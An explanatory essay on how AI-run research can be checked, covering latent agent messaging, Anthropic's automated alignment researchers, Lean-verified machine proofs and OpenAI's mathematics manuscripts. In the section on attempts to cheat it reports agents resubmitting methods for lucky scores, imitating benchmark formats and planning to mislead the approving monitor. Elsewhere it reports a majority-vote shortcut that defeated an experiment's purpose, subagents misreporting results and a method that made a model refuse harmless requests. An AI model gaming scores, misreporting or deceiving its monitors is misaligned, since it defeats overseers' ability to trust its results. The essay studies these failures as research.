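A company may release only a summary of its model's chain of thought. Li and colleagues warn that such a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A research system should therefore record whether its trace contains the original chain of thought or a summary.

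### When agents stop writing to each other

In a system with several agents, the messages between them are often the easiest part of the trace to follow. Most agents exchange plain text, which is readable but can be vague. In the bicycle study, for example, "the rainfall data" in a message could refer to either table.

Structured fields reduce this problem. If the coding agent had to fill in one field for the source of the rainfall data and another for when each figure became available, software could reject a message with an empty field or a time later than the forecast. The registry in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol works on a similar principle. An agent can still enter something false, but a reviewer knows which fields to check.

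Agents can also exchange numbers from inside their models. As a language model reads, it stores vectors (lists of numbers) for each piece of text in a key-value cache and uses them to produce the next piece. One agent can pass this cache to another instead of writing a message for it to read.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) found this kind of exchange about 2.5 times as fast as text and roughly 3% to 5% more accurate. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports communication 8.5 times as fast as with text in early experiments. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that needs no extra training, raises accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points, and cuts the wait for the receiving agent's first output by a factor of up to 12.2.

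Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the agents are sharing useful thoughts. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether they were by giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question. Zhang and Li used a similar method, but they edited the data instead of the message.

In one test, the cache clearly carried information. The receiver needed invented facts that only the sender had. The main model tested answered 100% of the questions correctly with the right cache, and 23% to 25% with a cache that lacked the relevant facts, about what guessing among four options would give.

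On standard mathematics and science questions, which the receiver could attempt alone, the main models scored about the same with another question's cache as with the right one (within 2.8 percentage points). On a set of medical questions, blanking the cache reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, but using the wrong question's cache reduced it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently benefited from having some cache, whatever question it came from. When Cheng and colleagues tested the released version of Cache-to-Cache on questions that required the sender's facts, they detected no transfer of question-specific information.

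Such tests can show that information passed between two agents, but not what it was. A reviewer has no message to read, and a developer can't correct one line of a plan and pass it on, as was done in the hand-over tests of a six-agent pipeline. Researchers can examine a model's internal numbers, as the AlphaZero case will show, but this takes far more work than reading a message. *Beyond tokens* (2026) recommends direct exchange when agents work closely together, when language is the main source of overhead, and when people can interpret the channel well enough to debug it.

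Research systems often won't meet these conditions, since an experiment that runs for hours gains little from a faster message. Developers could use caches within a stage and require a text or structured file at each hand-over. The next agent should work from that file alone. If it also received the cache, the real content of the message might be in the cache, and the file might be only a readable account of it.

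## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: judging research by measured results

A language model's written reasoning may not show how the model reached a result, but people can still test the result. Anthropic has tried this with alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that look for ways to train bad behavior out of a model. The agents work on ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure, so software can score every attempt.

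### From literature search to score

A run deals with one kind of behavior and lasts up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving:

1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with a short recipe for each method they find.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, then chooses a training method to try.
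3. The agent writes a mini-paper that explains the method and why it should work. The system freezes this text before training, so the agent can't adjust the explanation to fit the result.
4. One monitor reads the code for broken rules. Another compares the code with the mini-paper, and rejects the method if they differ materially or if the mini-paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the run.
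5. The method trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The agent posts the score and code to a shared forum and starts again.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score is the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, regardless of its results on the others.

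### Safeguards against a misleading score

A model could score well for reasons that have nothing to do with better behavior. Chen and colleagues guard against this in several ways:

- **Capability checks.** The evaluator tests general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It disqualifies a method if the trained model does clearly worse on any of them.
- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents never see this benchmark or learn which one it is, and its data sits under a user account that they can't read.
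- **Open-ended audits.** Using a tool called Petri, a Claude model invents new scenarios, talks to the trained model for up to five turns and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10.
- **No copying from a stronger model.** If Claude wrote the training answers, a small model could improve just by imitating Claude, and nobody would learn whether the method itself worked.
- **No benchmark data in training.** The monitor that reads the code enforces this rule and the ban on copying.

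The capability checks can miss real declines. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator accepted these drops because, with only 200 test prompts, it can't distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Any one of the drops could be noise, but drops in all ten models suggest a real decline. In a blog version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say the methods "largely" preserved general capability, which is more accurate than the paper's abstract.

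### Results on ten failures

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
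| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

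The top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for every failure, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The audits found safer behavior in almost every comparison. The audits are the best evidence here because Chen and colleagues had already used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

They also show that a benchmark score can overstate how well a method works. The winning method against deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but its audit rating improved only from 7.5 to 5.7, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well, at 5.4. One from the bottom slightly improved the benchmark scores but worsened the audit rating to 8.1. For prompt injection, the winner improved the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, but the middle method had already reached 2.5. Four methods for each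 of two failures are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that the later part of the search may achieve little outside the benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. One team of agents working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one, but only 2.0% on a third, and it worsened results on a fourth. When teams working on jailbreaks were each given one benchmark, their methods barely changed the scores on the others, on average.

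A method can also score well by producing behavior nobody wants. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues used audits to give ten failures a combined score. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but it made the model refuse harmless requests, and the system rejected it because somebody had anticipated that problem and included a check for it.

In an early test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were trying to improve that score, so the figures don't show that the version they worked on is about as safe as the released one.

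### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 training ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven failures, and for all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, who saw about 150 scores per failure and kept the best, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores. Some of the agents' advantage is therefore luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 8 points too high. The average of 6.4 hours also includes failures for which no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. For the other four failures,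 the average was 8.6 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They see a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. To compare people and agents as researchers, one could let people revise their ideas using the same evaluator as the agents, or compare people's ideas with each agent's first attempt.

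In another experiment, 30 runs that started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of agents had read the same human literature, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary.

### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' chains of thought, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They identified 39 cases of cheating (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some cases belong to more than one group. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

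Some of these attempts were easy to recognise because the agents wrote down what they were doing. One planned to describe its training data as generic so that the monitor wouldn't notice the resemblance to a benchmark. An agent that kept such plans out of its chain of thought would be harder to catch, so the true rate could be higher than 2.4%. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on a high score might try harder.

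Cheating also differs only slightly from ordinary search. Resubmitting one method 150 times breaks the rules, but trying 150 slightly different methods and keeping the highest score is how the system is meant to work. In both cases the highest score can be due to luck, so the audits matter even when every agent follows the rules.

### Could people follow the winning methods?

The winning method against deception is a good test because its mini-paper is published, with slight edits. The model in this run, Gemma-2-2B, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may still say Sydney if the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or if the prompt contains the mistake.

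The method records the model's answer to the plain question and trains the model to give the same answer under pressure. On its own, this might teach the model to contradict or ignore anything a user adds. The agent therefore also made pairs of prompts that differ only in that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Other examples teach it to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

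A person who knows how developers train language models could understand this method, and the best human idea for deception used the same central mechanism. But the mini-paper takes some effort to read because it calls the method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing" and describes six overlapping families of training examples. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of every mini-paper, and the ratings rose during the run for all ten failures. It is unknown how much longer a person would take to understand the later mini-papers.

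People can follow a method without knowing why it works. The agent wrote its explanation before training, so the explanation is a prediction, and a high score supports it only weakly. To test it, someone could remove the paired prompts and train the model again.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test of this kind for sycophancy. When they restricted the agents to ordinary training on examples, with almost complete freedom over the data, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they also allowed a technique that trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no such restrictions. There was only one run per condition, but the results suggest that the training objective matters more than the data, a useful finding that no single mini-paper could provide.

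### Freedom to plan

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgments. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, though one of their best methods brought no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

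According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of this study, giving the agents too much structure "hurt their progress badly". The structure was a fixed workflow: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a small test, run the full training and analyse the results. Agents without it often began with a small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea, and trained a model fully only if the assumption held.

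Wen and colleagues report the finding more cautiously in the original study. They list it among preliminary results from their development logs, say they did not validate it at full scale, and give no figures for it. They also found that some guidance helps, since agents did better when each started with a different, deliberately vague direction.

If the finding holds, it is an objection to making research legible by prescribing its steps. A fixed workflow helps readers find the plan and the test, but it can force an agent to finish a plan whose main assumption is wrong. Process supervision, discussed with the six-agent pipeline, could cause the same problem if people insist on the steps they would have taken themselves.

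But an agent can plan freely and still keep a readable record. The August agents had to write a mini-paper and wait for approval before every training run, and they still made progress on all ten failures. It isn't clear how much faster they would have been without this requirement, because Chen and colleagues tested removing the forum, the literature review and internet access, but not the mini-papers. Running the same team with and without mini-papers would directly measure how much this kind of legibility slows the agents down.

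The April study also shows why it may be worthwhile. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose that answer. This defeated the purpose of the experiment because it ignored the weak teacher. Methods that exploited such patterns also scored well on test data from a different source, so a held-out test wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem, but anyone who read the method would have seen it.

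Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, and understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to be legible.

### Judging the output or the process

In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because they know its authors are competent and tried to be accurate. For an AI system, evidence about the process includes its behavior on tasks that people can check and what researchers can learn about its internal workings.

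Carlsmith thinks such evidence becomes more important as outputs become harder to judge. Outputs are easiest to judge when a number measures success, as in Anthropic's two studies. Results in ordinary experimental science are harder to judge, but the field has a good record because people can make predictions and test them. Mathematical proof also allows strong checks, as the next case shows. He worries most about conceptual research, such as an overall strategy for making advanced AI safe, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

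Evidence about a process is arguably just more evidence about outputs. If people trust an agent on a task they can't check because it did well on tasks they could, they are betting that its good behavior will carry over. Carlsmith largely accepts this. He describes evaluating a process as understanding how a system generalises, and says that most real evaluation mixes this with evaluating outputs. The distinction is still useful because a reviewer can examine the process when the score isn't enough. It also helps explain why, as *FARS* argues, reviewers can't assume good faith in machine-written papers.

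Another argument, which some AI safety researchers call "automation collapse", is that automation can speed up the search for safety methods without speeding up the work of assurance. If AI agents write a method and people check it only with tests that people designed, people still have to explain why a model that passes those tests will be safe in situations the tests didn't cover. That explanation has to be as strong as it would be for a method written by a person. Agents could write the explanation too, but people would then have to check their reasoning, which might be difficult.

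The best reply is that people can reuse an explanation many times. Chen and colleagues inspected each benchmark by hand before including it, then used the benchmarks to score hundreds of methods. Progress could be much faster even if assurance took as long as before, which is consistent with the argument.

I think this reply is only partly right. Tests that are good enough to judge one method may not be good enough to pick the best of 150, because the search favors methods that exploit whatever the tests miss. The model that scored 48.0 by refusing harmless requests is an example. People therefore need to know more about the gaps in the tests as agents search harder.

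### Research without a usable score

Much research has no benchmark to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments.

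The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both of which mean rejection.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But the agent on the data project rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues had told both agents to explore for longer, so the problem here was a lack of structure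 that the agents would follow.

The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five errors. In the logs, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. A reviewer could therefore have confirmed much of what the papers reported and still had good reason to reject them.

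Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. A second attempt at the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways, but newer models may do better.

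The agents had an AI reviewer, which might provide the missing score. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter reviewer would accept a good paper or rejects everything. Before using it as a score, someone would need to test it on strong papers, and then check whether it still worked after agents had made 150 attempts to get a higher score from it.

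## Machine-written mathematics: proofs that are checked but may not be understood

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It applies the same fixed rules to every proof, so the check remains reliable however many attempts an agent makes to pass it. In 2026, AI developers used the proof assistant Lean to check machine-written proofs about problems that had been open for decades.

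### What Lean checks

In Lean, an author writes a formal statement and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. The tactics replace each goal with simpler ones until none remain. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, which describes an early AI prover, includes a school-level example in which the model proves that if x is less than 2 and |x − 2| = p, then x − p = 2 − 2p. The proof first shows that |x − 2| equals −(x − 2), because x − 2 is negative, and then uses a linear arithmetic tactic for the remaining algebra.

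Lean turns the commands an AI chooses, called tactics, into a complete proof in which each step applies a basic rule. The kernel, a small program of a few thousand lines, then checks every step. The tactics and the AI can both make mistakes, but the kernel rejects any step that breaks a rule, so people only have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. Programmers have also written independent checkers that people can use to check a proof again.

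Such a proof is highly auditable by Rasheed and colleagues' criterion. A model may need days to find it, but a computer can often check it in minutes, and the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

A Lean file can pass the checker without containing a full proof. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and gives only a warning. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to find, since Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. When OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra in August 2026, the files contained no "sorry", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*.

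### When the formal statement means something else

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this is the statement its reader has in mind. Subtraction is a simple example. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number. There is no −1 among them, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. It follows that

(2 − 3) + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3,

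where most readers would expect 2. The harmless-looking rule (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers. It is true for integers, where 2 − 3 = −1, and for natural numbers if one adds the assumption that b is no larger than a.

Here the author would notice the problem because the proof would fail, but a mismatch is more dangerous when it makes a statement easier to prove. Suppose someone defines the error of a bicycle forecast as the forecast minus the number of hires, both natural numbers. A forecast of 150 on a day with 200 hires then has an error of 0, because 150 − 200 = 0 in Lean's natural numbers. Lean would accept a proof that a model forecasting 0 every day never makes an error.

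A person therefore has to read the definitions, including those taken from a library, and then the statement and its assumptions. If the assumptions are too strong, the theorem covers fewer cases than its title suggests, and if they contradict each other, it covers none. For example, you can prove any claim about whole numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3, because no such number exists to serve as a counterexample.

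This is usually much less reading than the proof, but it can still take an expert. A statement in advanced geometry may depend on many layers of definitions, and few people know both the geometry and Lean. The research organization Epoch AI faced this problem when it assembled 68 problems for a benchmark. An existing Google project had formalized 50 of them, and Epoch used AI to formalize the other 18. The statements passed Epoch's first review, but its staff warn that they are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

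Even a valid proof of the right statement may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that the model had found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

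### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are sorted into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. One of the boldest claims would rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function whose real part exceeds 7/8, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.

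OpenAI says in its announcement that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions. The repository puts the share at about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 families had exactly one main result, about 156 of those results would have a Lean version. The percentage doesn't apply to the 722 manuscripts, since one family can contain several. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalized results may be faulty. It plans to add more Lean proofs, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it will issue corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

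On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A Lean proof would very likely have exposed the mistake, because the step after a wrong sign normally doesn't follow logically. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

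Outside confirmation is much slower than this. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of them with a Lean proof. He expects acceptance to take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks that most of the results will turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that OpenAI's consultation with an independent advisory group was not an endorsement of the proofs, and that the group wants companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists can't use. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, which appears to be wrong.

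Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read were better at citing other authors.

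Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures don't affect the correctness of results with a Lean proof. A proof that passes the kernel is just as good however many attempts failed before it, unlike a benchmark score picked as the best of many. The failures matter more for results without a Lean proof, because if a model writes arguments for thousands of problems and people keep the convincing ones, they will also keep convincing errors.

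Lean also can't confirm how a model found a proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem has a similar cause. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and it carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the solution took 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. More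 than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticizing the company for announcing the result without taking the time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

Even a flawless Lean proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. The evidence for that would be a trace of the run, including every file and source the agents opened.

### Thirteen approaches in one night

A smaller project left a much fuller record of how a model arrived at its proofs. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) had an agent study attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. They wanted to find H*(f), the smallest number of heads a simple one-layer model needs to compute a given yes-or-no function f of n bits.

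For functions that depend only on how many of the n bits are 1, the agent found that H*(f), the number of heads needed, is exactly the number of times the output changes as the count of ones goes from 0 to n. With three bits, majority outputs 0, 0, 1, 1 for zero, one, two and three ones. The output changes once, so one head is enough. Parity, which checks whether the count is odd, outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. That is three changes, so it needs three heads.

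For other functions the agent proved a lower bound. Each head contributes a fraction whose top and bottom are both linear in the bits, so the score of a model with H heads is

S(x) = c + N₁(x)/D₁(x) + … + N_H(x)/D_H(x),

and the model answers yes when S(x) is positive. The denominators are always positive. Multiplying the score by all of them therefore leaves its sign unchanged and produces a polynomial of degree at most H. If no polynomial of degree below 3 has the right sign for every input, the function needs at least three heads. Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow the main idea, so a machine-written proof isn't bound to be obscure.

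The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, worked for about nine and a half hours without web access or human help. Its instructions were to try different strategies, keep a register of them grouped by mathematical idea rather than wording, and mark a strategy as blocked if what remained was as hard as the original problem. The agent registered 13 families of approaches. Some failed on small cases, and it set others aside because they needed a lemma it couldn't prove. Viswanathan and colleagues credit this process with keeping several plausible but unsupported generalizations out of the final answer.

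They waited until then to ask the agent to formalize the core results, which took 22 minutes. A Lean expert checked that each formal statement matched the paper's claim in meaning, assumptions and scope, and people reorganized the code so that others could read and reuse it. People also started and steered a separate search for a function that needs more heads than the lower bound. The agent's first example had 128 bits, and after further requests it found one with ten.

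Even with the register, Viswanathan and colleagues say that long runs like this are difficult to inspect and steer, mainly because of the volume of material. The log contains 949 tool calls and 272 intermediate messages, and the agent produced 640,000 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of that output would take about 32 hours, more than three times as long as the run. Much of it would not be worth reading. The agent kept monitoring stalled searches, repeated a wrong explanation before correcting it, and announced a new bound that it later dropped because an existing one was stronger. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest tools that summarize the branches of a run and track the status of each claim, though nobody has tested whether these would lead to better research.

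Lean checks that the theorems follow from their definitions, so nobody needs to read the log to confirm this. The log matters more for the approaches that the agent gave up, because the Lean proofs cover only the results that survived. The register contains the agent's own account of why each abandoned approach failed. If the agent wrongly marked a promising idea as blocked, a mathematician would have to find the mistake by hand.

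### The four color theorem

Mathematicians were arguing about unreadable proofs long before language models existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. If some maps needed five colors, one of them would have the fewest regions. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They also showed that a map with any of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that still needed five colors, which is a contradiction. A computer checked the reductions in about 1,200 hours, and no person could have repeated the calculations by hand.

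The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in his 1979 paper "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". He argued that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and confirm each step. Nobody could do this for the computer's part, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on evidence that the machine had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians in which a genius called Simon proves many results that the others can check, then begins to announce results that they can't. Eventually "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, though people have better grounds for trusting computers.

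Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on empirical assumptions, for instance that they had made no slip in a long calculation. Edward Swart added that computers are more reliable than people at checking long lists of cases. A discovery in the early 1980s supported Swart's view, when Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken then repaired the error.

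In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. Readers no longer had to trust the programs that Appel and Haken had written, only a small kernel and Gonthier's definitions. This answers most of Tymoczko's worry about reliability. His parable now fits OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts much better than the ones with Lean proofs. A reader who can't follow an unformalized paper has little reason to believe it except the model's record on other problems, which is also why the Martians believed Simon.

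In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the mathematician William Thurston argued that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand why it was true. He thought the aim of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that theorems were only part of that.

As a young man, Thurston quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He concluded that he had published results without passing on the way of thinking behind them, and that people believed he was finishing off the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and that field grew.

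Releasing 722 manuscripts in one day could have the first effect on many fields at once. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the association urged a return to science centered on human understanding, in a statement that the mathematician Terence Tao shared. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences about the major results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group believes that publication only starts the process and that people need time to understand the work.

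Still, an obscure proof that passes Lean is a good starting point. Mathematicians can use it to learn the answer to an open question, which could save them years of trying to prove the opposite. They can also simplify the proof bit by bit and have the kernel confirm each version. The proof of the four color theorem became somewhat easier to follow in the 1990s, when a second team reduced the list of arrangements to 633. An obscure proof that nobody has formalized is much less useful, because a reader who gets stuck can't tell whether the argument is deep or wrong.

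### Data, measurements and causes

The gap between formal and intended statements exists in empirical research too. Meiklejohn's system correctly kept each pair of recordings in either the training set or the test set, but the same recordings appeared in both. A valid Lean proof that no pair ever appears in both sets would not have ruled this out. If someone had known to state the requirement for individual recordings, a proof could have guaranteed it for every possible dataset, which no number of tests can do. Formal verification could therefore make some research software more dependable.

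Lean can't certify the data that goes into the software. For the bicycle study, it could confirm that a fall from 200 to 182 is a reduction of 9%, and even that the script calculates averages correctly. But the proof would have to assume that the rainfall column contains forecasts. That assumption is false, yet Lean's kernel would accept it and the conclusion that follows from it. Nor could Lean detect a blocked rain gauge or a mislabelled blood sample.

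Causal claims also depend on such assumptions. A theorem may establish that comparing two groups measures a drug's effect, provided that nothing else made the groups differ. Lean can check the theorem, but checking whether anything else made the groups differ requires information about the actual patients. Similarly, when the robot scientist Adam made a mistake about a yeast gene, rechecking its logic would not have revealed what its model of yeast left out.

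Tymoczko's objection matters less in empirical science. He feared that computers would make mathematics depend on experiments, but empirical sciences already depend on them. Scientists trust instruments whose inner workings they can't survey because they can calibrate them against known cases. They can calibrate a research agent in the same way, as the component tests did.

The attention study illustrates the limits of proof. Researchers had previously trained a small language model to do modular arithmetic and found that parity was barely detectable in the output of any single head but almost perfectly detectable in the heads' combined output. In the simplified model of Viswanathan and colleagues, a single head can't compute parity, which suggests a structural reason for this. But the theorem applies to one layer of attention with unlimited width and exact arithmetic. Determining whether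 the trained model spread the calculation over several heads for the same reason would require examining that model.

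## AlphaZero and biological models: finding what a model knows by examining its internals

A research system can record everything it does and still contain a step that nobody can explain. If the transport office forecast bicycle hire with a large neural network, a reviewer could rerun the network and get the same figure for next Tuesday. But a planner who wanted to know why it forecast 140 bicycles rather than 200 would find only the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the arithmetic that combines them.

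Many models that scientists use are like this. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, points out that in biology the input is hard to read too, because a genome model takes in long strings of DNA letters. Researchers examine the internals of such models partly to check them and partly in the hope of finding something about biology or chess that people haven't noticed.

### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

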